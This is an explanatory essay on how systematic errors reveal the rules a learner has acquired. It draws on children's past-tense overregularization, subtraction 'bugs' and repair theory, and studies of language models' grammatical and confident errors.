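# Systematic errors as evidence of the rules a model has learned

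## What does it mean to infer a rule from a mistake?

A systematic error is a wrong answer that recurs in a predictable form on a definable class of inputs. Psychologists and linguists have long treated such errors as evidence of what a learner has learned, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now do the same. A standard example is a small child who says "goed" instead of "went". The essay *Words and Rules* also lists "comed", "bringed" and "holded". The child is unlikely to have learned any of these words from her parents, and if she heard them from another child, we would still have to explain why that child said them. She could have picked up "went" by hearing it, but she seems to have built "goed" herself, probably the way English forms "walked" from "walk". Linguists call this overregularization, which means applying the regular pattern to an exception.

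Applying the same reasoning to a machine requires some idea of how the machine learns. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetical steps, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights, and no one writes down a rule for the network to follow. The procedure starts with random weights and runs the network on training examples, which in the simplest case are inputs paired with the answers the designer wants. It measures how far each output is from the wanted answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times. A language model is a network trained on text to give a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

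The training examples don't single out one rule either. Suppose an input is a row of three switches, each on or off, and the answer is yes or no. There are eight possible inputs. If the training examples cover five of them, a rule that fits must give the right answer on those five but can give either answer on the other three, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules fit perfectly. With N possible inputs and n distinct training examples, 2^(N − n) rules fit, and for a language N has no upper limit. Something besides the examples (the learner's structure, its starting state, the training procedure) leads it to one of these rules, which may not be the one its teacher had in mind.

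The intended rule is the relation between inputs and outputs that the teacher or designer wanted the learner to acquire. The learned rule is the relation that describes what the learner does, including on inputs outside its training.

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko showed drawings of invented creatures to children aged four to seven and asked for the plurals of their invented names. Ninety-one per cent gave "wugs" as the plural of "wug", and the same proportion gave "glasses" for "glass". But only 36 per cent produced "tasses" from the made-up word "tass", which rhymes with "glass", and 28 per cent produced "nizzes" from "niz". Most of the others repeated the word unchanged. The adult rule adds an extra syllable after a hissing sound. The children behaved as if they had memorised "glasses" and otherwise followed a simpler rule, adding an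 s or z sound unless the word already ended in a hissing sound. Both rules could give the same answers on everyday words the children knew, so a tester who used only those words might have credited them with the adult rule.

A child who repeats a word unchanged may be stuck rather than applying a rule. Berko answered that 62 per cent of the children said "two tass" "with a great deal of conviction". This supports her view, though judging conviction from a child's voice is subjective.

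### Three things "has learned a rule" can mean

In the weakest sense, a learner has learned a rule if the rule correctly describes what the learner does. A stronger sense requires a process inside the learner that carries out the rule, for example by detecting the final sound of a word and adding the ending that fits. The strongest sense requires an explicit structure of symbols, such as "past tense = stem + -ed", which the learner consults and applies to any stem.

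A system can fit a rule without carrying it out, and can carry out a rule that isn't written anywhere inside it. A child who had memorized the past tense of every regular verb separately would fit the rule "add -ed" on all those verbs, even though nothing in her head adds -ed. An old thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it cools carries out the rule "turn on the heating below 18 degrees", but the rule isn't written anywhere in it. A programmable thermostat has the rule written as a line of code.

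In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. The grammars yield the same infinite set of sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's English, but each boy is guided only by the one he studied. Quine added that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies in the fitting sense, without knowing it. He held that a rule guides a person only if the person knows it and can state it. This is stricter than requiring that the rule be explicitly stored, since a stored rule might be unconscious.

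Quine was troubled by the middle ground he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, on which speakers unconsciously follow one set of rules when another set would yield the same sentences. If there is a fact about which set they follow, the sentences can't be evidence for it, because both sets yield the same ones. Quine allowed that a speaker's other dispositions might be evidence, such as which transformations of a sentence or which inferences the speaker will accept. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms, but argues that he did not.

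An error can rule out one description of a learner's behaviour and favour another. But errors, like correct answers, cannot distinguish between two mechanisms (the processes inside the learner that produce its answers) that would give the same answer to every input. So evidence that a rule describes the learner's behaviour is not yet evidence that a process inside the learner carries out that rule, still less that the learner stores it as a formula.

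Language models are close to perfect on many points of grammar, but correct output alone doesn't show whether a model is applying a rule or recalling memorized associations. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examines this question for the German definite article. German uses "der" for masculine nouns as subject, and also for feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. The researchers found changes to a model's weights that would swap one article for another in a single combination of gender and case. If the model worked out gender and case and then looked up the article, such a change should leave the other combinations mostly unaffected. Instead, the changes often affected other combinations too, and the weights most affected by different swaps overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. The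 result is stronger evidence against a rule that handles each combination separately than against rule-like processes in general, because two combinations that use the same article could share the mechanism that produces it.

### Systematic errors, slips and confident errors

A slip, unlike a systematic error, is a wrong answer that does not recur when the learner meets the same or an equivalent item again. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language software. It defines systematic errors as those that share a common cause, such as a term missing from the dictionary, and contrasts them with random errors, which have no single cause. That definition suits an engineer who can check the dictionary, but when the cause is what one is trying to find, it is safer to define a systematic error by its pattern rather than its cause.

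In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of English grammar, each with a thousand pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In 24 categories, the model on average gave the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability, both early and late in training. The researchers suggest that the model may favour sentences whose neighbouring words often occur together. It would then give a higher probability to a verb that agrees with the nearest noun, even when the verb should agree with one further back. This rule predicts the model's preference in some of the categories. In others, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences happen to use different verbs, so the error may come more from the test's word lists than from grammar.

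Calling an error recurrent also requires saying whether it recurs within one run or across several. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how language models handle rules from invented languages, describes a model that produced "togetherqw", apparently because it took "together" as a stand-in for a missing verb. Within one run, a model tended to keep the strategy it began with, but in another run the same model might adopt a different one. An error can therefore be systematic within one run but look like a slip when several runs are compared.

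A confident error is a wrong answer that the model assigns high probability, or that it gives nearly every time someone asks the question. These are two different ways to measure confidence.

To measure a model's confidence by probability, researchers multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of its answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets about 0.68. Many researchers use only the first token as a shortcut. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and varied the text before it, and the answer's probability changed. They were comparing this kind of confidence with the confidence a model states in words, and changing the context shifted the gap between the two by about as much as the gap itself. A reported probability therefore means little unless the report also gives the text that preceded the answer.

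Measuring by agreement means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counting how often the answers match in meaning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and fifteen such samples all agree with it. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. This suggests that self-consistent errors are not noise, although Tan and colleagues don't settle the cause and mention common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility.

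Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) treats this as a separate family from measures based on probability and agreement. An error that is confident by any of these measures need not be systematic. For example, a model may name the wrong capital for one country in all fifteen samples and get every other capital right. That error involves only one country, so there is no class of inputs for a rule to cover.

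A model can also give a wrong answer confidently when in some sense it knows the right one, so its confidence does not show that it lacked the knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected factual questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked plainly, then made small, natural changes to the wording of the prompt until some answers went wrong. Models gave between 9 and 43 per cent of those wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

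### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, which is subject to limits of memory and attention. English grammar permits a phrase like "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", but almost everyone has trouble understanding it. On Chomsky's view, the listener knows the rule but lacks the memory to apply it twice. He adds that a grammar describes what a speaker knows, not the steps by which anyone produces a sentence.

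Two years later, in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, the applied linguist S. P. Corder (1967) applied the distinction to second-language learners. He used "mistake" for a lapse of performance caused by tiredness, strong emotion or a failure of memory, and "error" for a deviation that reflects the learner's current knowledge of the language, which he called transitional competence. He argued that a learner's errors are evidence of a definite system that the learner is using, even though it is not yet the right one. When a two-year-old says "This mummy chair", adults take it as a sign of how far the child has got, and Corder wanted teachers to treat their pupils' errors the same way.

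Corder's "error" is roughly a systematic error and his "mistake" roughly a slip, but the match is inexact in one important respect. Corder held that lapses of performance are characteristically unsystematic, whereas Chomsky included errors "random or characteristic" among the things a theory of competence sets aside. If Chomsky is right, some errors recur regularly but are not evidence of the rule the person knows. The nested clauses are an example. Corder conceded that it is hard to tell which of a learner's deviations are errors and which are mistakes.

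It is unclear where to draw the line between competence and performance in a language model, or whether there is one. Katzir, quoted in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), holds that these models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. The paper itself would locate competence in the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance in its replies to questions. *XCOMPS* (2025), a test of conceptual knowledge in several languages, instead places competence in the network's internal activity, and sentence probabilities somewhere between competence and performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a network trained to predict human text is primarily a model of human performance, including its lapses.

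The results of Simhi and colleagues are awkward for Katzir's position, because a model that answers a question correctly until someone rewords it seems to have a competence that it does not always use. Katzir could reply that the wording is another input that affects how the learned rule applies. That reply seems correct if the rule is meant to describe the model's behaviour, but it leaves open whether the model has the fact.

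### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that errors are the main evidence of learned rules. Corder takes it from the psychologists Brown and Fraser, who wrote in 1964 that systematic errors are the best evidence that a child has rules of construction. The main argument for it is that a correct answer may be mere repetition, and even if it isn't, it fits every rule that gives the same answer as the intended rule in that case. Correct answers can mislead experts too. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that their network, which interprets miniature invented languages, was perfectly systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) then found failures in the same network, both on the original grammar and on slightly altered ones.

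The main argument against the strong claim is that correct answers can also show a rule. "Wugs" is the correct plural of the made-up word "wug", and no child had heard it before being tested, so it shows a productive rule about as well as "goed" does. Language models pass this kind of test too. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested them on made-up words in four languages, and they did about as well as people. Perhaps, then, "goed" is evidence of a rule mostly because it is novel and not because it is wrong.

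The weak version is that errors are only one useful source of evidence, alongside correct answers to new items and measurements inside the network. This is plausible because a recurring error shows at least that the intended rule does not fully describe what the learner does. The objection is that an error may come from a memory limit, a badly built test item or an accident of wording, and anyone who infers a rule from such an error ends up worse informed than before.

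## Why can a mistake say more than a correct answer?

Column subtraction is a good way to test the two versions of the claim, because anyone can work out by hand what answer a faulty rule would give on any problem. Some children never borrow. In each column they subtract the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. Researchers call a faulty procedure like this a "bug", and they call this one "smaller-from-larger". On 58 − 23, a child with the bug gets 35, which is correct because the larger digit is on top in both columns. On 63 − 29, the correct answer is 34, but the child takes 3 from 9 in the units column and gets 46.

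Suppose a teacher knows that a child uses one of these two procedures and wants to find out which. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the answer on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Suppose also that a child following either procedure slips on 5 per cent of problems, and that a slip is equally likely to produce any of the other 99 whole numbers from 0 to 99. A child with the bug then answers 46 with probability 0.95, while a child who subtracts correctly answers 46 with probability 0.05/99, or about 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is

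0.95 ÷ (0.05/99) = 1,881

so an answer of 46 favours the bug by about 1,900 to 1. By the same calculation, an answer of 34 favours the correct procedure by about 1,900 to 1. On 58 − 23, both children answer 35 with probability 0.95. The ratio is 1, and the teacher learns nothing.

A correct answer to 63 − 29 is therefore exactly as informative as the wrong one, because the information comes from the choice of problem. A diagnostic item is a test input on which two or more candidate rules give different answers. For these two procedures, 63 − 29 is a diagnostic item, while 58 − 23, on which they agree, is not.

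Even with a ratio of 1,900 to 1, the probability that the child has the bug depends on how common the bug is. If one child in fifty has it, the odds before the test are 1 to 49, and an answer of 46 raises them to about 39 to 1. The ratio also depends on the unrealistic assumption that slips are spread evenly over all the possible answers. A child who knows how to borrow may sometimes forget to, and reverse the digits instead. If a quarter of the slips on this problem took that form, the ratio would fall to 0.95 ÷ 0.0125, or 76 to 1. A second problem with the same kind of error would raise it to 76 × 76, or nearly 5,800 to 1, provided that a slip on one problem doesn't make a slip on the other more likely. This is the main reason to give a recurring error much more weight than a single one.

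### What a correct answer can rule out

Another common bug is called "0−N=N". A child with this bug borrows properly except when the top digit is zero, and then writes down the bottom digit. On 60 − 29 the child gets 49 instead of 31. Smaller-from-larger also gives 49, so the answer is strong evidence that something is wrong but doesn't favour either bug over the other. The teacher can find out which bug is more likely by setting 63 − 29. A child with 0−N=N borrows normally and gets 34, while a child with smaller-from-larger gets 46. A correct answer of 34 therefore favours 0−N=N over smaller-from-larger by about 1,900 to 1.

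Mistakes probably seem more revealing because a tester often doesn't know in advance which items will get different answers from the learned rule and the intended one. An error, unless it is a slip, shows that the rules differ on that item, while a correct answer leaves this open. In two-digit subtraction problems where the top number has the larger tens digit, 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits need no borrowing, so a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets more than half of such problems right. A child who writes N as the answer to 0−N goes wrong on only nine of the 100 pairs and would score about 91 per cent, and most teachers would put the errors down to carelessness.

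However, an error may not show which faulty rule the child has learned. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, give the example of Max, who works out 437 − 284 as 253 instead of 153. His teacher tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 in the hundreds column when he borrowed. In fact, Max subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives the same wrong answer. He has never borrowed, so he doesn't understand the teacher's explanation and concludes that he must be stupid.

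The two explanations predict the same answer here only because of the digits involved. In a column with 3 over 8, smaller-from-larger gives 8 − 3 = 5, and borrowing without reducing the next column gives 13 − 8 = 5. For any digit t over a larger digit b, the two bugs give b − t and 10 + t − b, which are equal only when b − t = 5. On 63 − 29, where b − t = 6, they give 46 and 44.

| Procedure | 58 − 23 | 63 − 29 | 60 − 29 | 437 − 284 |
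|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 34 | 31 | 153 |
| Smaller-from-larger | 35 | 46 | 49 | 253 |
| 0−N=N | 35 | 34 | 49 | 153 |
| Borrowing without reducing the next column | 35 | 44 | 41 | 253 |

None of these problems separates all four procedures by itself, but 63 − 29 and 60 − 29 together do.

### Learning to choose the right problem

Brown and Burton built a computer model that broke arithmetic into small subprocedures, such as finding the column to borrow from, and stored faulty versions of many of them. By swapping in a faulty version, the program could compute the answer a child with that bug would give to any problem. They turned the model into BUGGY, a game for trainee teachers in which the computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug. The players set problems and see the pupil's answers. When they think they have found the bug, they must answer five new problems as the pupil would.

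In the game, one team began with the example 17 + 5 = 13, from a pupil who was adding up all the digits (1 + 7 + 5). The team guessed instead that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 is 12, 1 + 2 is 3, and the 1 from the tens column goes in front. They became confident after trying similar problems, including 18 + 6, where both rules give 15. The game then gave them 21 + 39, where the team's rule gives 51 and the pupil's gives 15.

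In another game, a student teacher decided that the pupil wrote the bottom digit after the top number. Every problem he set had fewer digits on the bottom than on the top, and every answer fit this rule. The game then tested him on 8 + 12, with the 8 on top. He answered 812, but the pupil's answer was 128, because the bug put the single-digit number after the other one, whether it was on the top or the bottom. Brown and colleagues point out that he had collected only confirming evidence. They recommend keeping at least two hypotheses in mind and choosing problems for which the hypotheses predict different answers.

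Some hypotheses can't be separated this way. Brown and colleagues describe two bugs that both turn 38 + 46 into 174. One pupil adds each column without carrying, counts the carries he should have made, and writes the total in front. Another writes the carried 1 to the left of the 3, reads the two digits as 13, and adds 4. By their account, the two bugs give the same answers to every problem, so a teacher would have to ask the pupil or watch him work to tell them apart.

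Practice with the game helped. Twenty-four student teachers took a test before and after playing for about an hour and a half. Each test had ten sets of worked problems, seven with errors from a single bug and three with errors that had no common explanation. On the sets with a bug, they gave complete and correct explanations 55 times out of 168 before playing and 75 times after. On the other sets, they correctly said there was no pattern 9 times out of 72 before and 13 times after, but they also proposed more patterns that fitted only some of the errors (22, up from 15). The changes on those sets were small enough to be due to chance, but practice at finding rules in errors may also make people more likely to see rules that aren't there.

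### Predicting the digits of a wrong answer

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) then used the approach to try to diagnose 1,300 pupils from their answers to 20,000 test items. Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, explains that the diagnostic program, DEBUGGY, compares a pupil's answers with the answers that each bug in a library would give, and rates the pupil as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent with the best match. By Orey's count, the library has 110 simple bugs and 20 combinations.

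The standard for a match was demanding. According to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), saying that a pupil has a bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong over a whole test, and the digits of each wrong answer. A library of 130 bugs needs such a standard because many random slips will match at least one of them. For the single problem 15300 − 9522, Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that bugs produce, and 14222 appears more than once because different bugs lead to it. But if a child's wrong answers were random numbers from 0 to 99, the chance that a particular bug would match three in a row would be one in a million, and the chance that any of the 130 would do so would be at most 130 in a million.

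Predicting only that a child will get borrowing problems wrong is a much weaker test, because every bug in the table that affects borrowing leads to roughly the same prediction. So does the hypothesis that the child finds borrowing hard and guesses.

The method could reveal rules behind mistakes that looked random to teachers. Brown and colleagues describe a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher thought for much of a school year that he did arithmetic at random, and the researchers at first agreed. When a word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191, which is what his rule gives: 5 + 8 is 13, so he writes 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he writes 1 again; and 2 + 1 is 3. The teacher, who saw only the final answer, decided that he had trouble with word problems too. The same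 rule also accounted for mistakes in his multiplication, which is good evidence for the diagnosis because the rule had been inferred from addition.

### Why these bugs and not others?

In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987), VanLehn stresses that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". Children don't learn the smaller-from-larger bug from their teachers, just as they don't learn "goed" from their parents, so it must come from somewhere else.

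Under Brown and VanLehn's repair theory, the child knows only part of the correct procedure and improvises when it fails. Suppose a girl hasn't learned to borrow. On 63 − 29, she gets stuck at 3 − 9 in the units column, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. She can't ask for help during a test, so she finds some simple way to carry on, which they call a repair. She might swap the digits and write 6, which gives 46. She might reason that taking nine apples from three leaves none, and write 0, which gives 40. She might leave the column blank, or give up on the problem. Researchers had observed each of these bugs in real pupils.

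The theory also includes "critics", a child's expectations about what written subtraction should look like, such as that an answer has no gap in the middle. A child rejects a repair that would immediately violate one of them. Brown and VanLehn assume that any repair can follow any impasse unless a critic or a similar condition blocks it. This makes it risky to add a repair just to account for one troublesome bug, because the theory then applies that repair to every other impasse and predicts bugs there too.

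A theory that permits any procedure can account for every observed bug, so Brown and VanLehn required that the theory not generate what they called "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no pupil will ever show them. One star-bug borrows correctly when the next digit is a zero but not in the ordinary case, even though children learn the ordinary case first. The requirement makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. A theory that permits every procedure must divide its probability among all of them, so observing any particular bug gives it little support. However, the list of star-bugs rests on expert opinion, and a bug that nobody has seen may just be rare.

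Repair theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct subtraction, 21 were known bugs, ten were bugs that no one had yet observed, and one was a star-bug, a procedure that borrows perfectly but never gets past the units column. When Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, and five more were observed within three months. Those five are the most impressive results, since the theory can't have been adjusted to fit bugs that no one had found.

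But the theory covered only 21 of the 89 bugs known at the time, and 0−N=N was not among them. Brown and VanLehn found that adding nine special conditions, such as "the top digit is zero", would raise the total to 43. They rejected the change because they had picked the conditions to fit the data and considered them about as arbitrary as a list of the bugs themselves. That seems the right decision, although it leaves most of the known bugs unexplained.

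VanLehn later tried to fill the gap with an account of how children learn from examples. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, even when they should borrow from the adjacent one, so they answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. VanLehn found this bug in six of 375 pupils who had bugs. Their textbooks introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, where the adjacent column is also the leftmost. The examples therefore fitted both rules, and some children ended up using the wrong one. A three-column problem such as 365 − 109 is a diagnostic item here because the two rules give different answers.

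Young and O'Shea (1981) gave a simpler account in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*. They wrote subtraction as a production system, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action, such as "if the bottom digit is larger than the top one, borrow". They modelled children's errors by removing rules or adding inappropriate ones. For example, a child who has practised only on problems that need borrowing may learn to borrow every time. Their model accounted for about two thirds of the errors that weren't mistakes in recalling number facts, such as 7 − 3 = 5.

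Young and O'Shea's two thirds is a share of errors, while Brown and VanLehn's 21 out of 89 is a count of kinds of bug, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A few common bugs can account for a large share of errors. Brown and VanLehn also objected that not every change to a set of rules produces a bug that children have, so the theorist has to choose the changes carefully. In their view, the model's success mostly shows how flexible the notation is, and the real explanation is in the informal stories about why a child would have lost or gained a particular rule. Still, Young and O'Shea's account is useful to a teacher who only wants to know what a pupil is doing.

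### Pupils without a diagnosis

The most serious difficulty is how many children the method leaves out. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. (This Burton is John Burton, not the Richard Burton who worked on BUGGY.)

Some of these children may have been making ordinary slips, in which case there was no rule to find. Others may have followed a rule that wasn't in the library. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a more recent system that infers from pupils' answers how they have wrongly combined basic skills, without relying on a hand-made list of bugs. Searching through more candidate rules should find rules for more children, but it will also find more accidental matches,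 so it needs more diagnostic items to tell the candidates apart.

The answers alone may also not be enough to identify a child's method. Orey notes that Young and O'Shea found it crucial to see the children's worksheets, including the crossings-out and small borrowed digits. DEBUGGY did not use these. Orey also cites the psychologist Herbert Ginsburg, who asked children to think aloud and found that their work was seldom random. A child whose answers match no bug may still have a clear method that a conversation would reveal.

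Orey and Burton conclude that diagnosis from error patterns is unrelated to what a clinical examination shows about a child's understanding, and that the clinical approach seems better. Orey's earlier thesis made a similar comparison, using interviews in which children explained subtraction with bundles of toothpicks and with coins, but it covered only five eight-year-olds. Even if the finding is right, it may not count against inferring rules from errors, because errors are evidence about the procedure a child follows, and the interviews were partly about the child's understanding of subtraction. A child can follow a faulty written procedure and still understand what it means to take nine pennies from a pile.

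### Bugs that change

The remaining possibility is that a child's procedure changes. VanLehn reports that bugs may appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching and sometimes in the middle of a test. Often one bug replaces another, which researchers call bug migration. If a child has the smaller-from-larger bug on Monday and a different one on Wednesday, it is hard to say that Monday's errors showed what the child had learned.

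It is unclear how common this is. Orey, Young and O'Shea found an unprompted change of procedure in only two of 51 test papers, and in both cases the child had been making an error consistently and then began to get it right. But a bug has little time to change in a single sitting. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* (Birenbaum, Kelly and Tatsuoka, 1992) found that a relatively large number of bugs were unstable, and that the stable ones tended to be infrequent.

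Defenders of repair theory reply that we should expect migration. If a bug is a repair, then a child who is stuck at the same point on another day may choose a different repair. The theory also implies that bugs can replace each other only if they are repairs to the same impasse. Take 404 − 187, where the correct answer is 217. A child who doesn't know how to borrow from a zero may skip that step and get 227, or borrow from the next column along and get 127. Both repairs get past the same impasse, so the child may give one answer on Monday and the other on Wednesday. A different bug changes the zero to a nine and takes nothing from the hundreds, which gives 317. In Brown and VanLehn's analysis, a child with this bug has learned half of the procedure for borrowing from zero and never gets stuck, so this bug should not alternate with the other two.

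*On the Representation of Procedures in Repair Theory* (VanLehn, 1983) describes a third-grader's subtraction test. The boy got the first four problems right, including the ones with simple borrowing. The next two required borrowing from a zero. On one he crossed out the zero but skipped taking 1 from it. On the other he gave up on borrowing and subtracted the smaller units digit from the larger. A program looking for a single bug would have classified the two errors as inconsistent, but both follow from not knowing how to borrow from zero.

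Another of VanLehn's examples is a pupil who switched between three repairs in one test. The pupil borrowed from the leftmost column on some problems, didn't borrow from any column on others, and borrowed from the correct column on two. VanLehn had predicted that these three repairs would occur together, because each is a way of dealing with an ambiguous idea of which column to borrow from. If he is right, the pupil's correct borrowing on those two problems came from the same faulty knowledge as the errors. A teacher who looked only at those two problems would have concluded that the pupil understood borrowing.

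In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (1985), VanLehn says that a 1982 study confirmed repair theory's "surprising prediction" of migration, but the prediction wasn't made entirely in advance. Brown and VanLehn already had anecdotal cases in 1980, and they wrote that they had first reacted to the data with disbelief because they had assumed that a child's bug would be as stable as a bug in a program. The prediction also depends on the extra assumption that children remember a repair for the length of a test and then forget it. Brown and VanLehn said that if the prediction failed, this assumption might be wrong rather than the theory. That is reasonable, but it means that a successful prediction can't count entirely in the theory's favour either. The restriction on which bugs replace each other is better evidence than migration itself, since many theories would allow children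 to be inconsistent but few would predict which inconsistencies to expect.

If repair theory is right about these children, an error is better evidence of what a child hasn't learned than of what the child will answer next time. Suppose a child who can't borrow chooses at random among three repairs that lead to three different answers. Each answer then has a probability of about 0.32, which makes it about 630 times as likely under this hypothesis as under correct subtraction. That likelihood ratio is a third of the earlier figure but still strong evidence. The evidence gets weaker as the number of permitted repairs grows, which is another reason to keep the theory's list short.

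Birenbaum and colleagues found similar results in algebra. They also tried rule-space analysis, which uses a pupil's pattern of answers to estimate which underlying skills the pupil has mastered, and found that its diagnoses were more stable than diagnoses of particular bugs. This may be partly because its categories are broader, so a pupil can change bugs without changing category. The broader diagnosis may be enough for a teacher deciding what to explain next, but it doesn't predict the digits of the pupil's next wrong answer.

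## What do children's errors such as "goed" show?

Children's past-tense errors come and go, much as some subtraction bugs do. Abe, a boy whose father recorded him from the age of two and a half to five, once said "Daddy comed" and in the next sentence "a doctor came". A child usually starts by correctly using the few irregular past forms she knows. Some months later she also begins to say "comed" and "goed", and these errors die away over the following years. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped development because the percentage of correct forms starts high, dips and rises again.

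In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues found no stage in which "goed" replaces "went", although textbooks often describe the dip that way. They analysed 11,521 utterances containing past forms of irregular verbs, from recordings of 83 children's everyday speech. The median overregularization rate was 2.5 per cent, counting overregularized forms as a share of overregularized and correct forms combined. "Yesterday I come" doesn't count either way, because the child hasn't put the verb in the past tense.

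With such a low rate, a child might begin with a long run of correct forms by luck. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, an earlier version of the study with 69 children, tested this possibility. A boy called Adam produced 424 correct irregular forms before his first recorded error, and his rate over the whole period was about 1.74 per cent. If that rate had been the same from the start, the probability of such a run would have been

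(1 − 0.0174)^424 ≈ 0.0006

For a girl called Sarah, who began with 253 correct forms, the probability that the run was luck was 0.0004. The calculation assumes that each form is independent of the one before. If Adam always used the same form twice in a row, he would have had only 212 independent chances to make an error, and his probability would rise to about 0.02. The other three children whose recordings began early enough had runs so short that they could have been luck. So the evidence for an early correct period is good, but it comes mainly from two children.

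Adam got a little worse at verbs he had already used correctly, which made up 15 of the 23 he overregularized. In his worst month he overregularized 6 per cent of the time.

### A memory that blocks a rule

Marcus and colleagues explain the errors by proposing that children memorize irregular forms and also have a rule, "add -ed", that can apply to any verb. Suppose a girl wants to say that she went to the park. If she recalls "went" as the past of "go", this blocks the rule and she says "went". If she doesn't recall it, she applies the rule and says "goed". Each time she hears "went", her memory of it gets stronger, so the errors become rarer.

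Adults can make the same error. Most people would probably say "shended" if asked for the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame", because hardly anyone has heard the correct form, "shent". Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, puts the adult rate of overregularization at about one in 25,000 opportunities.

This account also explains why the errors start when they do. A child who hasn't yet learned the rule can't fall back on it, so when her memory fails she should leave the verb unmarked and say "I sing yesterday". Before Adam began to overregularize, he put "-ed" on only 8 per cent of the regular verbs that needed it, compared with 73 per cent during the period of errors. Sarah's figure rose from 44 to 85 per cent.

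It is harder to explain why children stop, since parents rarely correct these errors. When Abe said "I writed on it", his father replied "Oh that's right". Correction may not help much anyway. After one child said that her teacher "holded" some baby rabbits, an adult asked whether the teacher had held them, and later whether she had held them tightly. The child replied, "No, she holded them loosely." If a child's grammar allowed both "writed" and "wrote", she could not conclude from hearing "wrote" alone that "writed" was wrong. On Marcus and colleagues' account, her rule is not faulty, and she only needs to remember "wrote" more reliably.

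A child who thought "goed" and "went" equally good would say "goed" about half the time, and a child whose new rule had displaced her memory of "went" would say it nearly always. Any rate reliably below 50 per cent would show that the irregular form has priority, but the observed rate of 2.5 per cent looks much more like the occasional failure of a system that usually works. The errors suggest that the child can add -ed to "go", but the theory depends equally on the 97.5 per cent of correct forms, which suggest that something usually stops her. The idea of a "goed" stage probably survived partly because few earlier researchers had counted the correct forms.

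If Marcus and colleagues are right, an occasional error like "goed" can be good evidence of a rule, even when the child also knows the exception. A child who says "goed" once and "went" the next 39 times has made something close to a slip, which Corder would have called a mistake of performance and set aside. But she makes the same kind of error with other verbs, so it isn't random.

The theory predicts more errors on verbs that are harder to remember. Marcus and colleagues used the parents' speech to estimate how often children heard each irregular past form. The more often parents used it, the less often children overregularized the verb. The correlation was −0.45 for Abe and averaged −0.33 for 18 other children, and it was negative for all of them. Irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, as "sing" sounds like "ring", should also be easier to remember. Children made fewer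 errors on them, but the average correlation was only −0.08.

### What a pooled rate hides

The figure of 2.5 per cent comes from pooling a child's uses of all irregular verbs, so a few common verbs can dominate it. Suppose a child uses the past tense of "say" 900 times and gets it wrong nine times. She also uses five rarer verbs ten times each and gets each wrong five times. In total she makes 34 errors in 950 attempts, a rate of 3.6 per cent. Yet she gets five of her six verbs wrong half the time, and the average of the six verbs' error rates is 42 per cent.

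Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, found this pattern in the recordings that Marcus and colleagues had used. After leaving out some doubtful verbs, Maratsos put Adam's overall rate at 3.6 per cent, but the rate was 54 per cent on the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that Adam used fewer than ten times in the recordings.

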